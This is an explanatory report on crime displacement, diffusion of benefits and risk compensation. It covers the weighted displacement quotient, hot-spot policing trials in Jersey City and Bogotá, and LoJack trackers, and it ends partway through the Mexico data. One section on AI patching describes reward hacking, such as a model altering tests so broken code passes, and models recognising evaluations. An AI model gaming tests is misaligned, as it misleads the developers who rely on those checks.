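# Displacement and risk compensation after safety measures, and what they suggest about patching AI systems

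## What displacement, diffusion of benefits and risk compensation mean

Displacement, diffusion of benefits and risk compensation are side effects of safety measures. Displacement occurs when a blocked harm reappears in another place or form. Diffusion of benefits occurs when harm also falls in places or cases the measure didn't cover. Risk compensation occurs when people who are better protected behave less cautiously and so lose some of the protection. Criminologists developed the ideas of displacement and diffusion through long debates about locks, cameras and police patrols. The idea of risk compensation comes mostly from road safety research.

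Displacement, diffusion of benefits and risk compensation all affect how much a safety measure reduces total harm. Suppose a city installs cameras in a car park and thefts there fall by half. Thieves may have moved two streets away (displacement) or given up on the whole neighborhood (diffusion of benefits). Drivers who now trust the car park may have started leaving laptops on the back seat (risk compensation), so that thefts fell by less than they could have. Nobody can tell which of these happened from the car park's figures alone.

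### Where a blocked crime can go

Clarke and Weisburd (1994), in *Diffusion of Crime Control Benefits*, credit the criminologist Thomas Reppetto with first describing the forms of displacement. An offender who meets an obstacle can change the place, time, target, method or type of offence. CREST, a British group that researches security threats, collected examples in a review of studies published up to March 2021. In one, a scheme for marking household property cut home burglaries, but business burglaries rose, a change of target. In another, residents fitted anti-burglary devices, and vehicle theft, robbery and bicycle theft went up. Offenders tended to shift the time of their crimes when they thought a patrol scheme was temporary.

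Later writers added new perpetrators to the list. CREST's example is the port of Rotterdam, where employees became involved in cocaine trafficking after the port tightened its security. They bypassed checks or passed on information and access cards. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Defining Displacement*, a guide for police departments, calls the arrival of new offenders replacement and reserves "displacement" for changes that existing offenders make to carry on. The distinction matters to a detective but makes little difference to total harm, because cocaine does the same damage whoever lets it through. This report therefore counts new perpetrators as displacement.

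The Center calls displacement benign when the displaced crime does less harm than the original, as when robbers turn to petty theft or a street drug market moves from a residential block to a remote area. It also calls displacement benign when total crime falls, as when a target area has 100 fewer crimes and a neighboring area has 50 more. Displacement is malign when it makes matters worse, for instance by shifting crime toward more serious offences or more vulnerable victims. These labels depend on judgments about how to weigh harm to different people. For example, the Center's list of benign outcomes includes spreading burglaries from a few repeat victims across many households, which leaves the newly burgled households worse off.

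### How much crime should move

Whether a security measure prevents crime or displaces it depends on why people offend. An older view in criminology holds that offenders have a fixed disposition to crime and that circumstances determine only where and when they act on it. If that is right, a lock only moves a burglary to another house. Clarke and Weisburd trace the belief that displacement is inevitable to this view.

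Routine activity theory, which Lawrence Cohen and Marcus Felson proposed in 1979, implies the opposite. A crime needs a likely offender, a suitable target and no one able to guard it. The amount of crime therefore depends as much on the supply of targets and guardians as on the supply of offenders. Removing targets or adding guardians reduces crime, and the theory gives no reason to expect that crime to move elsewhere.

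Rational choice theory falls between these extremes. Cornish and Clarke (1987), in *Understanding crime displacement*, start from the opportunities, costs and benefits of each kind of crime. Offenders will switch only if a substitute offers similar rewards without much more risk or effort. *The Evidence on Displacement*, from the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, gives the example of a casual shoplifter, who is unlikely to travel to a distant supermarket when the local one tightens its security. Someone stealing to pay for an addiction has a stronger motive to look for alternatives. Offenders also prefer places, targets and methods they already know, so crime that does move tends not to move far.

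The strongest evidence against a fixed disposition comes from research on suicide rather than crime. When England and Wales made the domestic gas supply non-toxic, suicides by that method ended, and researchers found no substantial shift to other methods. Clarke and Weisburd attribute this to the lack of a close enough substitute. Systematic reviews of crime prevention also provide evidence against a fixed disposition, since they find displacement in only a minority of the instances examined.

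A weakness of rational choice theory is that it can fit almost any result, because one can conclude that the substitutes were attractive if crime moved and poor if it did not. The theory is useful only when someone assesses the substitutes before seeing the outcome.

### How benefits spread

Evaluators had long noticed that crime sometimes fell where nobody had done anything to prevent it, and called this a "halo effect" or "free bonus", among other names. Clarke and Weisburd proposed "diffusion of benefits" as a standard term and explained it by two processes, deterrence and discouragement.

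Deterrence works through offenders' fear of getting caught, so a measure can reduce crime even where it isn't in place. In the north of England, an operator with a fleet of 80 double-deck buses fitted live cameras to two of them and dummy cameras to three more. Vandalism and graffiti fell sharply across the whole fleet. The operator had taken one of the camera buses around local schools, and the press had reported that some young vandals had been caught. Barry Poyner, who evaluated the scheme, concluded that children knew the cameras worked but did not know which buses carried them. Clarke found a similar effect with Caller ID, a device that shows the number of an incoming call. Annoying calls fell by about 20% in parts of New Jersey where only 1 to 2% of customers had the device.

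Discouragement works by making crime take more effort or bring less reward, and it needs no increase in the risk of arrest. On one British public housing estate, burglars often went after the cash in coin-fed gas and electricity meters. A prevention project replaced the meters only in homes that had already been burgled, yet the risk of burglary fell across the whole estate, probably because burglars could no longer count on finding a full meter in any given home. Replacing the meters was one part of a larger package, however, so how much it contributed to the fall is an inference.

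Deterrence can wear off when it depends on people overestimating the risk of being caught. During some drunk-driving crackdowns, drivers realized that they were less likely to be arrested than they had first thought, and Clarke and Weisburd accept that vandals could discover the same about cameras. Their paper also draws its cases from studies that found diffusion by accident, so it makes a good case that diffusion happens but gives no basis for estimating how often.

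### Measuring what moved

To look for either effect, an evaluator compares three places. The target area receives the measure. The catchment area is the nearby zone where side effects would show. The control area lies beyond the measure's reach and reveals the general trend. Kate Bowers and Shane Johnson combined the three in 2003 into the weighted displacement quotient, which Ratcliffe and Breen (2011), in *Crime Diffusion and Displacement*, write as:

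$$\mathrm{WDQ} = \frac{B_1/C_1 - B_0/C_0}{A_1/C_1 - A_0/C_0}$$

*A*, *B* and *C* are the numbers of crimes in the target, catchment and control areas, and the subscripts 0 and 1 mean before and after the intervention. The denominator measures how much the target area improved relative to the control area, and the numerator measures the change in the catchment area in the same way.

Suppose crimes fall from 100 to 70 in a target area, rise from 200 to 210 in a catchment area, and stay at 1,000 in a control area. The target's ratio to the control falls by 0.03, from 0.10 to 0.07, and the catchment's rises by 0.01, from 0.20 to 0.21. The quotient is 0.01 divided by −0.03, or about −0.33. The measure prevented 30 crimes in the target area, but 10 moved next door, so the net gain is 20 crimes prevented and the offset is 33% of the original benefit.

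| Case | Target after (100 before) | Catchment after (200 before) | Control after (1,000 before) | Quotient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Displacement | 70 | 210 | 1,000 | −0.33 |
| Diffusion | 70 | 190 | 1,000 | +0.33 |
| Crime rising everywhere | 70 | 210 | 1,100 | +0.25 |

If crime in the catchment falls to 190 instead, the sign changes and the net gain becomes 40. The last row shows why a control area is needed. Crime in the catchment again rises from 200 to 210, but crime in the control area rises by 10%. The catchment's 5% rise is smaller than that, so what looked like displacement is counted as diffusion.

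A quotient of −1 means that displacement cancelled the whole benefit, and anything below −1 means that the measure did more harm than good. A quotient above +1 means that the spillover was larger than the direct effect. These readings hold only if crime in the target area fell relative to the control. If it rose in both the target and the catchment, the quotient would also be positive, and the failure could be mistaken for diffusion. Ratcliffe and Breen therefore report the target's own change alongside the quotient.

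The evaluator's choice of areas to compare matters as much as the formula. In a worked table from the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, crimes fall by 25 in the treated area and rise by 10 in an adjacent area. An evaluator who uses the adjacent area as the control will conclude that the measure prevented 35 crimes. If those 10 crimes came from the treated area, the true figure is 15. Diffusion causes the opposite mistake, because an effective measure can look useless when its benefit spreads into the control area.

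Even a careful design can miss displacement. In *Measuring Immediate Spatial Displacement*, Weisburd and Green studied the blocks around small, high-crime places in Minneapolis that had received extra police patrols. In one such place, a change of 49 emergency calls was enough to be statistically significant. The surrounding two blocks generated 1,116 calls a year. If all 49 calls had moved there, the count would have risen by about 4%, which is hard to tell from ordinary variation. Displacement and diffusion of equal size would also cancel out, leaving no change in the catchment area.

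Ken Pease, a British criminologist, considered an extreme case in which some burglars turn to robbery, some to check fraud and some to drug dealing. Each category then rises by too little for anyone to notice, so in Pease's words "even total displacement would be undetectable". A finding of no displacement is therefore good evidence about the substitutes that researchers checked but weak evidence about the rest. The rational choice argument helps a little, since it gives researchers a reason to expect offenders to pick similar crimes nearby and to look there first, but it can't show that nothing happened elsewhere.

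### Risk compensation and its arithmetic

Displacement mostly involves people who set out to do harm, while risk compensation involves the people a measure protects. They may "use up" the added safety through riskier actions, as the injury-prevention specialist James Hedlund puts it. Vrolix (2006), in *Behavioural Adaptation, Risk Compensation, Risk Homeostasis and Moral Hazard in Traffic Safety*, treats risk compensation as one part of behavioral adaptation, which covers any change in behavior that a safety measure causes, including changes for the better.

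Total harm on the roads is the number of crashes times the average harm per crash. Suppose new equipment cuts harm per crash by 40%, and drivers respond by taking more chances, so that crashes rise by 10%. Total harm is then 0.60 × 1.10 = 0.66 of what it was, a fall of 34%. Engineers expected a fall of 40%, so the change in behavior offset 6 of the 40 points, or 15% of the expected benefit. Crashes would have to rise by about 67% to wipe out the benefit entirely. If the equipment cut harm per crash by only 10%, a rise of about 11% would be enough. Evidence that people changed their behavior is therefore not enough to show that a measure failed.

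Evans (1991), in *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems*, writes the same idea as a formula in which the actual change in safety equals (1 + *f*) times the expected change. In the example, *f* is −0.15. At −1, people's responses cancel the entire benefit. Below −1, the measure makes people less safe, and above 0, people become more careful and add to the benefit. Evans dislikes the term "risk compensation" because it assumes an explanation that hasn't been shown to be right. The complaint is fair, since a driver may brake later in a car with better brakes without thinking about risk.

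Gerald Wilde's stronger theory, risk homeostasis, is that people adjust their behavior to keep a target level of risk, so protection alone cannot lower accidents in the long run. Sam Peltzman's economic model of driving leaves open how much of the safety gain is offset by riskier behavior. *People interact closer when a face mask is worn* (Aranguren, Cartaud and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes whether people compensate from how much they do. In Paris in 2021, experimenters with and without masks asked pedestrians for directions. Across more than 4,500 encounters, pedestrians stood an estimated 1 to 4 centimeters closer to an experimenter in a mask. In a virtual-reality experiment with 64 people, participants came 12 to 18% closer to masked characters, and the effect faded among those who did not think the mask made infection less likely.

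The team then put the results into a model of contagion, using assumptions unfavorable to masks. They assumed that a mask only halves the risk and that people stand 15 centimeters closer because of it. In the model, people were still better protected with a mask than without one. But only about a quarter of the pedestrians answered the question about perceived risk, and the net benefit comes from a model, not from a count of infections.

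### AI models, patches and reward hacking

An AI model is a computer program whose behavior comes from a very large set of numbers, its parameters, which training adjusts automatically. A language model first learns to predict text, and developers then refine it for particular tasks, a stage that heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026* calls "post-training". Much of this stage uses reinforcement learning, in which a person or a program scores what the model does and the training procedure makes high-scoring behavior more likely. The score may not capture what the developer wanted. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) defines reward hacking as obtaining a high reward by exploiting weaknesses in the evaluation instead of doing the intended task. For example, a model that has to repair a program might alter the tests so that the broken program passes. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, cites a comparison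 of two related models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, in which the rate of such exploits was 0.6% for the original model and 13.9% for the version with added reinforcement learning. The comparison covers one model family on one set of tasks, so it suggests a link but does not give a general rate. A patch is any change a developer makes to stop an observed misbehavior, such as further training, a corrected reward or a filter on inputs or outputs. According to the International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025), developers increasingly layer safeguards across training, deployment and later monitoring, so that the failure of one does less damage. Checking a patch is harder when a model has test awareness, meaning it recognizes that it may be in an evaluation, because good behavior in the test is then weaker evidence about ordinary use.

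## Extra police patrols at crime hot spots in Jersey City and Bogotá

Crime clusters in a small number of places. *Place-based interventions at scale* (Blattman, Green and colleagues, 2019) reports that 2% of Bogotá's street segments, the stretches of street between two intersections, accounted for all of the city's murders and a quarter of its other reported crimes between 2012 and 2015. Many police forces respond with hot spots policing, in which officers spend extra time where crime is most frequent. The usual objection is that offenders will simply move to nearby streets.

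Most researchers who evaluated hot spots policing treated displacement as a side issue, but two teams designed their studies to measure it. Crime on the streets around the hot spots also fell in Jersey City, New Jersey, but in Bogotá it seems, if anything, to have risen.

### Jersey City: few offenders moved, more changed their methods

Weisburd, Wyckoff and colleagues (2006), in *Does crime just move around the corner?*, looked for places where displacement would be easy to detect. They wanted small areas with a lot of crime, surrounded by areas with enough crime for a fall to show but not so much that a rise would go unnoticed. They also wanted crimes committed for money, because they assumed that offenders who needed the income would feel pressure to carry on whatever the police did.

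The researchers chose three sites in Jersey City: one for prostitution, around Cornelison Avenue; one for drugs and violent crime, around Storms Avenue; and one for burglary. The police did not carry out the plan consistently at the burglary site, so the researchers dropped it from the study. They drew two catchment areas around each of the other two sites, one made up of the adjoining blocks and one further out.

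The police then did much more than patrol. On Cornelison Avenue, two officers worked the target area full-time, and female officers posing as prostitutes arrested clients in seven sting operations. On Storms Avenue, the number of narcotics officers rose from two to nine, and prosecutors fast-tracked the cases of 21 repeat violent offenders. The police gave the catchment areas no extra attention. Officers carried maps of the target areas and had to justify any arrest they made outside them.

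Twelve trained observers made about 6,100 observations before, during and after the police operation, each time recording what they saw on a single block for 20 minutes. *The Police Foundation Displacement and Diffusion Study* (Weisburd, Wyckoff and colleagues, 2010) reports that in the first month the average number of prostitution events per observation in the target area fell from three to one, a drop of almost 70%. Observed drug activity on Storms Avenue fell by 55% in the first month and stayed down.

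Activity in the catchment areas fell too. After the team adjusted for citywide trends in calls to the police, prostitution in the two catchment areas around Cornelison Avenue was 38 to 64% below its earlier level, depending on the area and period. Drug activity around Storms Avenue fell by 33 to 80%, but there had been so little of it beforehand that the adjusted falls weren't statistically significant at the 5% level.

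The researchers also interviewed 98 people whom police had arrested in the target areas. In their final report to the US Department of Justice, *Does Crime Just Move Around the Corner?*, Weisburd, Wyckoff and colleagues (2004) found that only 3 of 31 prostitutes (9.7%) and 6 of 51 people from the drug site (11.8%) had moved their business elsewhere. Most lived close to where they worked. Prostitutes preferred streets where they knew they could find help, and both groups had regular customers who might not follow them. Dealers also worried about rivals, and one man said that you can't deal where you don't live because "that's how people get themselves killed".

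More of them changed their methods. Six of the 31 prostitutes (19.4%) and 13 of the 51 people from the drug site (25.5%) did so. Some prostitutes stopped soliciting on the street and had clients phone and collect them from home. Others changed their hours, working very late because they thought the police went off duty around 11 p.m., or early in the morning when clients were driving to work. One man from the drug site noticed that narcotics officers came on Mondays and Thursdays, so he stayed out of sight on those days. Almost nobody switched to another type of crime. One prostitute tried selling drugs, but she used them herself and fell out with her supplier.

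Weisburd and colleagues think the shift in method still left a net gain, because arranging to meet clients by phone takes longer than meeting them on a street corner, and neighbors no longer have to see the prostitution. That is plausible, but the observers could count only what happened on the street, so the 70% fall is in street prostitution and leaves out prostitution that moved into homes or was arranged by phone. Prostitution as a whole probably fell by less, though nobody measured it.

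Two other explanations for the fall in the catchment areas don't depend on hidden activity. Offenders did not know where the police operation ended, so they may have assumed it covered the next block too, the deterrence process Clarke and Weisburd described. Some of the people who had worked the surrounding streets were also in jail or had quit. The ethnographer who worked with the team interviewed prostitutes on and around Cornelison Avenue and found that a fair number had given up the trade.

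She also found more movement than the interviews with arrested people had shown, some of it to places outside both catchment areas. Weisburd and colleagues think the interviews understated movement because anyone arrested in the target area was still working there. Condoms, needles and broken glass also became more common in the outer catchment area around Cornelison Avenue, and observers recorded a spike in prostitution there in January. The team thinks a few people scattered to several spots for short periods and never established a new market.

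The study had no comparison sites because the researchers found no good match in Jersey City and observing more streets would have cost too much. Citywide call data helped them rule out a general decline as the whole explanation, but these data are a weaker substitute for the control area that the weighted displacement quotient requires. Emergency calls and interviews with residents did not show a significant fall even in the target areas, probably because few people lived there. The study therefore provides good evidence, but only about two street markets in one city. The lack of a burglary site matters because a burglar has no regular customers or turf to lose by working somewhere else. The conclusion of the 2006 paper is accordingly limited to "crime markets involving drugs and prostitution".

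### Bogotá: nearly 2,000 streets

Bogotá's mayor took office in January 2016 having promised to concentrate police and city services on the highest-crime streets. Blattman and colleagues persuaded the city to allocate these resources at random. Of 1,919 street segments with high or moderately high crime, 756 got extra police time for eight months. Control segments received about 92 minutes of patrol a day, and the chosen segments received 77 minutes more. The city hired no new officers, so the extra time came from other segments in the same patrol area. A patrol area typically has about 130 segments, and no more than two of them got extra time, so each of the others lost only about a minute a day.

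According to *Improving Security through Concentrated Policing in Bogotá, Colombia*, a summary by J-PAL, a research network that runs randomized trials, officers made six extra visits a day. Near bars and nightclubs, half of these visits were at night. The officers did their normal work, checking identity papers, frisking people and talking to shopkeepers. The city separately assigned 201 segments to receive better municipal services, mainly street lighting repairs and garbage collection, and 75 segments got both the services and the extra patrols.

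#### How control streets become contaminated

In a small trial with widely separated hot spots, researchers can compare treated streets with control streets and look for side effects on the streets in between. This doesn't work when the experiment covers a whole city. In Bogotá, 705 of the 1,163 streets that got no extra patrols were within 250 meters of one that did. Displacement of crime into those control streets would make the patrols look more effective than they were, and diffusion of the benefits would make them look less effective. The same problem arises whenever an evaluator uses a neighboring area as the control.

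The team dealt with this by sorting the control streets into bands by their distance from the nearest treated street: under 250 meters, 250 to 500 meters, and over 500 meters. Crime in the two outer bands did not differ significantly, so the team followed a rule it had published in advance and merged them into a single control group, treated as free of spillover. It then measured the direct effect of the patrols as the difference in crime between treated streets and control streets more than 250 meters away, and the spillover as the difference between control streets within 250 meters and those further out. To estimate the spillover more precisely, the team added tens of thousands of nearby streets outside the experiment.

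Even with random assignment, a simple comparison can show displacement that didn't happen. A street in the crowded center of the city has so many experimental streets around it that almost any random draw will put it close to a treated one. If the center also has more crime, streets near treated ones will have more crime even when none has moved. The researchers therefore simulated the draw many times to estimate how likely each street was to end up in each distance band, and gave more weight to streets that had landed in a band that was unlikely for them. They judged statistical significance by comparing the real result with the simulated ones, a method called randomization inference. An ordinary analysis without these corrections showed much larger and highly significant apparent displacement.

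#### What happened to crime

The effects on the treated streets were small. Control streets averaged 0.743 reported crimes over the eight months. Extra patrols cut that by 0.098, or 13%, and municipal services cut it by 0.133, or 18%, but neither fall was statistically significant. The two measures prevented about 100 reported crimes across all the treated streets. Crime fell by about 25% on streets in the top tenth for earlier crime, but that fall was not significant either.

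On streets within 250 meters of an extra patrol, crime rose by an estimated 0.017 crimes per street, or about 870 crimes across all 52,095 such streets. There were about 40 more crimes on streets near those with better municipal services. After subtracting the crimes prevented, the net increase was about 813 crimes, or 2% of the city's reported crime.

In an interview with Méndez Beck in *Priority Theme Spotlight*, Santiago Tobón, one of the researchers, explained how a study can miss displacement. Suppose a city has 100 hot spots with 10 crimes each, and police eliminate crime in half of them. The drop on those streets is easy to detect. But if each hot spot's 10 crimes spread over 20 neighboring streets, each of those streets gains only half a crime on average, which will probably not be statistically significant. A researcher could then report "no evidence of displacement" even though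 all 500 crimes still happened.

| Reported crimes, Bogotá | Estimated net change over eight months | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | +813 | −914 to +1,926 |
| Property | +990 | −316 to +1,941 |
| Violent | −177 | −894 to +347 |
| Homicide and sexual assault | −60 | −176 to +56 |

Every interval includes zero, so the team's firmest conclusion is that the program did not reduce total crime by more than 2 or 3%.

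These counts come from the January 2019 working paper, and some estimates changed before the study appeared in a journal. The published version, Blattman, Green and colleagues (2021), *Place-Based Interventions at Scale*, lowers the upper limit on any citywide fall in crime to 2%. It still reports modest direct effects and displacement to nearby streets, especially of property crime. For the 75 streets that received both measures, the working paper estimated a 57% fall in reported crime. The published figure is 45.6%, according to CEBCP's *Micro Places*, a summary by a crime policy research center. The working paper urges caution about the result for these streets, because there were few of them and they happened to start out with more crime.

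Another reason for caution about the rise of 813 is that the estimated increase nearby, 914 crimes, is larger than the total the treated streets would have had if the city had done nothing. At 0.743 crimes each, the 882 treated streets would have had about 655 reported crimes in eight months. Even if all of those had moved, they would not account for the increase, and the treated streets lost only about 100. Thieves who moved to less profitable streets may have stolen more often to make up the difference, but that would take about nine new crimes for each one that left. It's more likely that chance inflated the increase nearby, hid a larger fall on the treated streets, or did both. Blattman and colleagues say that the estimate isn't strong evidence of harm.

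The direction of the effect also depends on the method. In one alternative analysis, the team counted the treated streets within 250 meters of a street instead of only checking whether there were any. Extra patrols then appeared to reduce nearby crime slightly, but the estimate was very uncertain. In two others, the team assumed that a treated street's influence fades with distance. Patrols still appeared to push crime to nearby streets, though not significantly, while municipal services now appeared to reduce crime there.

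Police records are also incomplete. To report most crimes, a victim had to go to one of 19 police stations, and the team estimates that the records contain only about a fifth of all crime. If extra patrols made people more willing to report crimes, the comparison would be biased, but a survey of about 24,000 people showed no sign of that on the treated streets.

### What the systematic reviews found

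Researchers who pool many evaluations have usually found diffusion of benefits to be at least as common as displacement. In 2009 Rob Guerette and Kate Bowers reviewed 102 evaluations of situational crime prevention, which changes the setting of a crime instead of the offender. They found displacement in 26% of the 574 observations where either effect could have appeared, and diffusion in 27%. Where displacement occurred, it tended to be smaller than the original gain.

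Bowers and four colleagues followed in 2011 with a review of policing in small areas only. They found that crime fell in the target areas. The change in the catchment areas leaned toward diffusion but was not statistically significant. In 2014, Cody Telep and colleagues reviewed studies of police programs covering areas larger than hot spots. Most of the studies found neither displacement nor diffusion, and the rest found diffusion somewhat more often than displacement.

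*Hot spots policing of small geographic areas effects on crime* (Braga, Turchan and colleagues, 2019) is the largest of these reviews, covering 65 studies and 78 tests. Researchers reported a noteworthy reduction in crime or disorder in 62 of the tests. The average effect was small but statistically significant, both overall and in randomized experiments, where it was smaller. The benefits were more likely to spread into the surrounding area than crime was to move there.

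Blattman and colleagues argue that this consensus is weaker than it looks. The typical hot spots study had fewer than 30 treated places, so most could not have detected a small change spread over many neighboring streets. Weisburd and Green had made much the same point about Minneapolis. Researchers also tended to look for displacement only within a block or two (about 100 to 150 meters), and some measured it after the extra policing had ended. The Bogotá team found a difference between streets within 250 meters and those farther away, so a narrower search could have missed some of the displaced crime.

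The Bogotá researchers also doubt that the earlier results are as precise as they appear. In a 2014 review by Braga and others, 8 of the 13 estimates of spillover had a *p*-value below 0.001, meaning chance alone would produce a result that extreme less than once in a thousand times. The Bogotá study never reached that precision, despite a far larger sample. The researchers suspect that many earlier studies treated neighboring streets as independent when they weren't, which makes results look more certain than they are. They argue that policymakers should treat the direction of spillovers as unknown, and the average effect as possibly harmful.

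When Braga and colleagues updated their review, they cited the Bogotá results, along with studies that had found no effect or an increase in crime, as a reason the conclusions might have to change. After adding the new studies, they still found that diffusion was more likely than displacement. Pooling the studies addresses the complaint about small samples, and Blattman and colleagues concede that the existing studies have more statistical power together than separately. But pooling doesn't correct a flaw that many of the studies share. If most researchers looked only a block or two away, we can learn little from averaging their results about what happened three blocks away. Also, 51 of the 65 studies come from the United States.

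The two sides are closer than their summaries suggest. Of nine of the better hot spots studies, the Bogotá team counted six that found diffusion and three that found displacement. The average spillover in the 2014 review was a fall in crime of 0.104 standard deviations, and the corresponding 90% interval for Bogotá runs from a fall of 0.110 to a rise of 0.124, so the American average is just inside the Bogotá interval. Tobón said in the interview with Méndez Beck that the findings don't contradict the consensus but mean it is "too soon for a consensus".

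The policing also differed in ways that could explain some of the gap. In Jersey City, police saturated a small area, arrested people, and kept some of them off the streets for long periods. In Bogotá, officers doubled their time on scattered single streets, often with a similar street around the corner, without making more arrests there. Extra patrols without more arrests leave offenders free to move to the next block. Blattman and colleagues suggest testing whether extra patrols across clusters of neighboring streets would displace less crime.

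### Do crimes with a lasting motive move?

The Bogotá researchers propose that whether extra patrols displace crime or prevent it depends on the type of crime. A thief who needs money still needs it after a patrol passes, so he tries another street. Two men about to fight outside a bar may calm down if an officer walks by, and then they have no reason to fight elsewhere. The Bogotá mayor's office estimated that 81% of the city's homicides in 2015 resulted from fights. On this view, extra patrols should move property crime to other streets and prevent some violent crime for good.

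Blattman and colleagues presented this as one interpretation of the results in an abstract circulated before publication, and kept a version of it in their 2019 working paper. The journal abstract reports that property crime moved but omits the explanation.

The working paper's evidence that the program affected property and violent crime differently is the gap between a rise of 990 property crimes and a fall of 177 violent ones. If the program had no effect, a gap that large would arise by chance about 7% of the time. The probability drops to 1.7% in a model that allows for extra effects on streets with both measures, but that model relies on the 75 streets that started out with more crime. The main subgroup comparison that the team committed to in advance was between streets with different levels of earlier crime, not between types of crime.

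The rise in property crime and the fall in violent crime both look doubtful. The team's estimates imply that the treated streets lost only about 40 property crimes, so thieves moving elsewhere can't explain a net rise of 990. In the working paper's per-street figures, most of the fall in violent crime was on streets near those with better municipal services, not near those with extra patrols. The services were the less convincing part of the experiment, since contractors cleaned up 60% of the streets that needed it and residents barely noticed a difference. The fall in violence near those streets also disappears in all three of the team's alternative analyses.

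There is somewhat better evidence that patrols reduced violent crime on the treated streets themselves. The estimated reduction is 0.066 crimes per street, from 0.250, or about a quarter. This result is barely statistically significant, and it is not significant in the alternative analyses.

Blattman and colleagues also cite research from other countries. When Mexico stepped up enforcement against drug trafficking, the trade moved to neighboring municipalities. When police in India set up checkpoints for drunk drivers, the drivers took other routes. Drunk driving is hardly a planned crime, but a driver who sees a checkpoint still wants to get home. So for crime to move, the motive only has to outlast the encounter with the police, which could take minutes.

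Other cases fit this explanation less well. Car theft is a property crime with an obvious financial motive, yet in a similar trial in Medellín, Colombia, car thefts fell on the treated streets and nearby. The researchers estimated that car thefts fell by about 11% citywide. Weisburd and colleagues had picked their Jersey City sites because people there were offending for money. Those people kept offending, as the explanation predicts, but most stayed where they were and some changed their methods.

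A lasting motive may explain why offenders look for a way around the police, while the available substitutes determine which way they take. This is again Cornish and Clarke's rational choice argument. A phone thief in Bogotá could find another pedestrian one street over, but a dealer on Storms Avenue who moved would have lost his customers and risked being killed. Tobón similarly expects patrols to work against motivated crime only when the profits are concentrated in places that can't move or when offenders respond strongly to the risk of arrest, which requires a swift and effective justice system.

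## Hidden trackers and visible locks against car theft

A car thief who finds one car too hard to take can usually try the next one on the street, so rational choice theory predicts a lot of displacement in car theft. This prediction assumes that thieves know which cars are protected, but some security devices are hidden from them.

Suppose one car in fifty has a steel bar locked across its steering wheel. Thieves see the bar and take the car parked behind it, so the owner's gain is partly a neighbor's loss. Now suppose those cars have hidden transmitters instead, which let the police follow them after a theft. Thieves can't tell which cars have one, so they are as likely to pick the owner's car as before, but every car on the street is now slightly riskier to steal. The bus fleet with cameras on only a few buses worked the same way.

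Gonzalez-Navarro (2008), in *Deterrence and Displacement in Auto Theft*, writes the thief's decision as an inequality. Stealing a car is worthwhile when

$$B(1-p) - Jp \ge C$$

where *B* is what a buyer pays for the stolen car, *p* is the chance that the police find the car or the thief first, *J* is the cost to the thief of going to jail, and *C* is the effort of the theft. A hidden device raises *p* a little for every car in the area. A device that thieves can recognize raises *p* a lot for some cars and not at all for others, so thieves concentrate on the others.

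A thief might ignore a risk of 2 or 3% per car. Chop shops, the garages that break up stolen cars for parts, can't ignore it as easily because they handle many cars. *Lojack*, a set of university lecture slides, gives an example in which 3% of cars carry a transmitter. A shop that takes in 50 stolen cars a year has a 78% chance (1 − 0.97⁵⁰) of receiving at least one that the police can trace. At 100 cars the chance is 95%.

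### LoJack in American cities

LoJack is a radio transmitter about the size of a deck of cards, which installers can hide in many places in a car. When an owner reports a theft, the police switch the transmitter on remotely and follow its signal. LoJack went on sale in Massachusetts in 1986 and had reached 12 American markets by the end of 1994. Almost all buyers had it installed in new cars, so only about 2% of vehicles had one after five years in a market.

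The economists Ian Ayres and Steven Levitt studied LoJack's effects in *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution* (1998). They used data from 1981 to 1994 on 57 cities with more than 250,000 people, including data on each city's economy, policing and age structure. LoJack arrived in different places in different years, so they could compare changes in car theft between cities with and without it. They found a sharp fall in theft in central cities and a smaller one in the rest of the state.

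According to NBER's *Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area* (1997), a summary of Ayres and Levitt's working paper, car theft had fallen since LoJack's arrival by 50% in Boston, 35% in Newark and almost 20% in Los Angeles and Long Beach. Ayres and Levitt estimated that every three devices in a central city prevented one theft a year. At that rate, 2% coverage in a city with 100,000 cars, or 2,000 devices, would prevent about 670 thefts a year.

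The city figures only compare car theft before and after LoJack arrived, and theft was about to fall across the United States anyway. *Reducing criminal opportunity* (Morgan, Shaw and colleagues, 2016), a report for Britain's Home Office, compared the year LoJack reached each of ten states with the year car theft peaked there. In four of the ten, theft had peaked before LoJack arrived. New York had three years of steep falls before LoJack went on sale there, and in Miami theft kept rising for several years afterward. Boston is the most convincing case for LoJack, because car theft fell from 1986 while violent crime kept rising until 1991. The comparison is crude, since LoJack was concentrated in cities and most of the data cover whole states, but it suggests that LoJack helped in some places and did not start the national decline.

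Ayres and Levitt also checked whether car thieves had turned to other offences, and found that rates of other crimes did not change appreciably. This is evidence against displacement, although Pease's warning that displacement can be spread too thinly to detect still applies. The result also makes it less likely that the fall in car theft was just part of a general fall in crime. Morgan and colleagues describe Ayres and Levitt's study as finding benefits for other crimes too, but the study's abstract doesn't support that.

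Most of the benefit of a LoJack goes to people who didn't buy one. The police recovered 95% of stolen cars that had the device, against roughly 60% of all stolen cars, and the average loss per theft was about $1,000 instead of $4,000. But for an owner with theft insurance, the insurer would have covered most of that loss anyway. Ayres and Levitt estimate that buyers get less than a tenth of the total social benefit, and that in high-crime areas the social benefit of an extra device has been as much as 15 times its social cost. People therefore buy too few, and the discounts some insurers offered were far too small to correct this.

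### The same device on recognizable cars in Mexico

In Mexico, Ford agreed to be LoJack's only customer for several years. It installed the tracker for free in new cars of certain models, beginning with the Windstar minivan in the state of Jalisco in 2001. By 2003 the program covered nine models in four states, which include Mexico City and Guadalajara. The cars had no sticker, but Ford's dealers advertised heavily which models had the tracker, so a thief who knew the model and the state could make a good guess about whether a car had one.

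In *Deterrence and Geographical Externalities in Auto Theft*, Gonzalez-Navarro (2013) matched the thefts that Mexican insurers recorded between 1999 and 2004 with sales figures for each model, state and model year. He couldn't use unprotected cars as a control group because the protection might have affected thefts of those cars too, the same problem as with neighboring streets in Bogotá. Instead, he compared each group of cars with its own earlier theft record and allowed for the trend in each state.

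| Group of cars | Thefts a year before | Estimated change | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoJack models, LoJack states | 247 | −119 (−48%) | 2 |
| Same models, other states | 42 | +22 (+52%) | 5 |
| Other models, LoJack states | 3,873 | −298 (−8%) | 236 |
| Other models, other states | 824 | +42 (+5%) | 49 |

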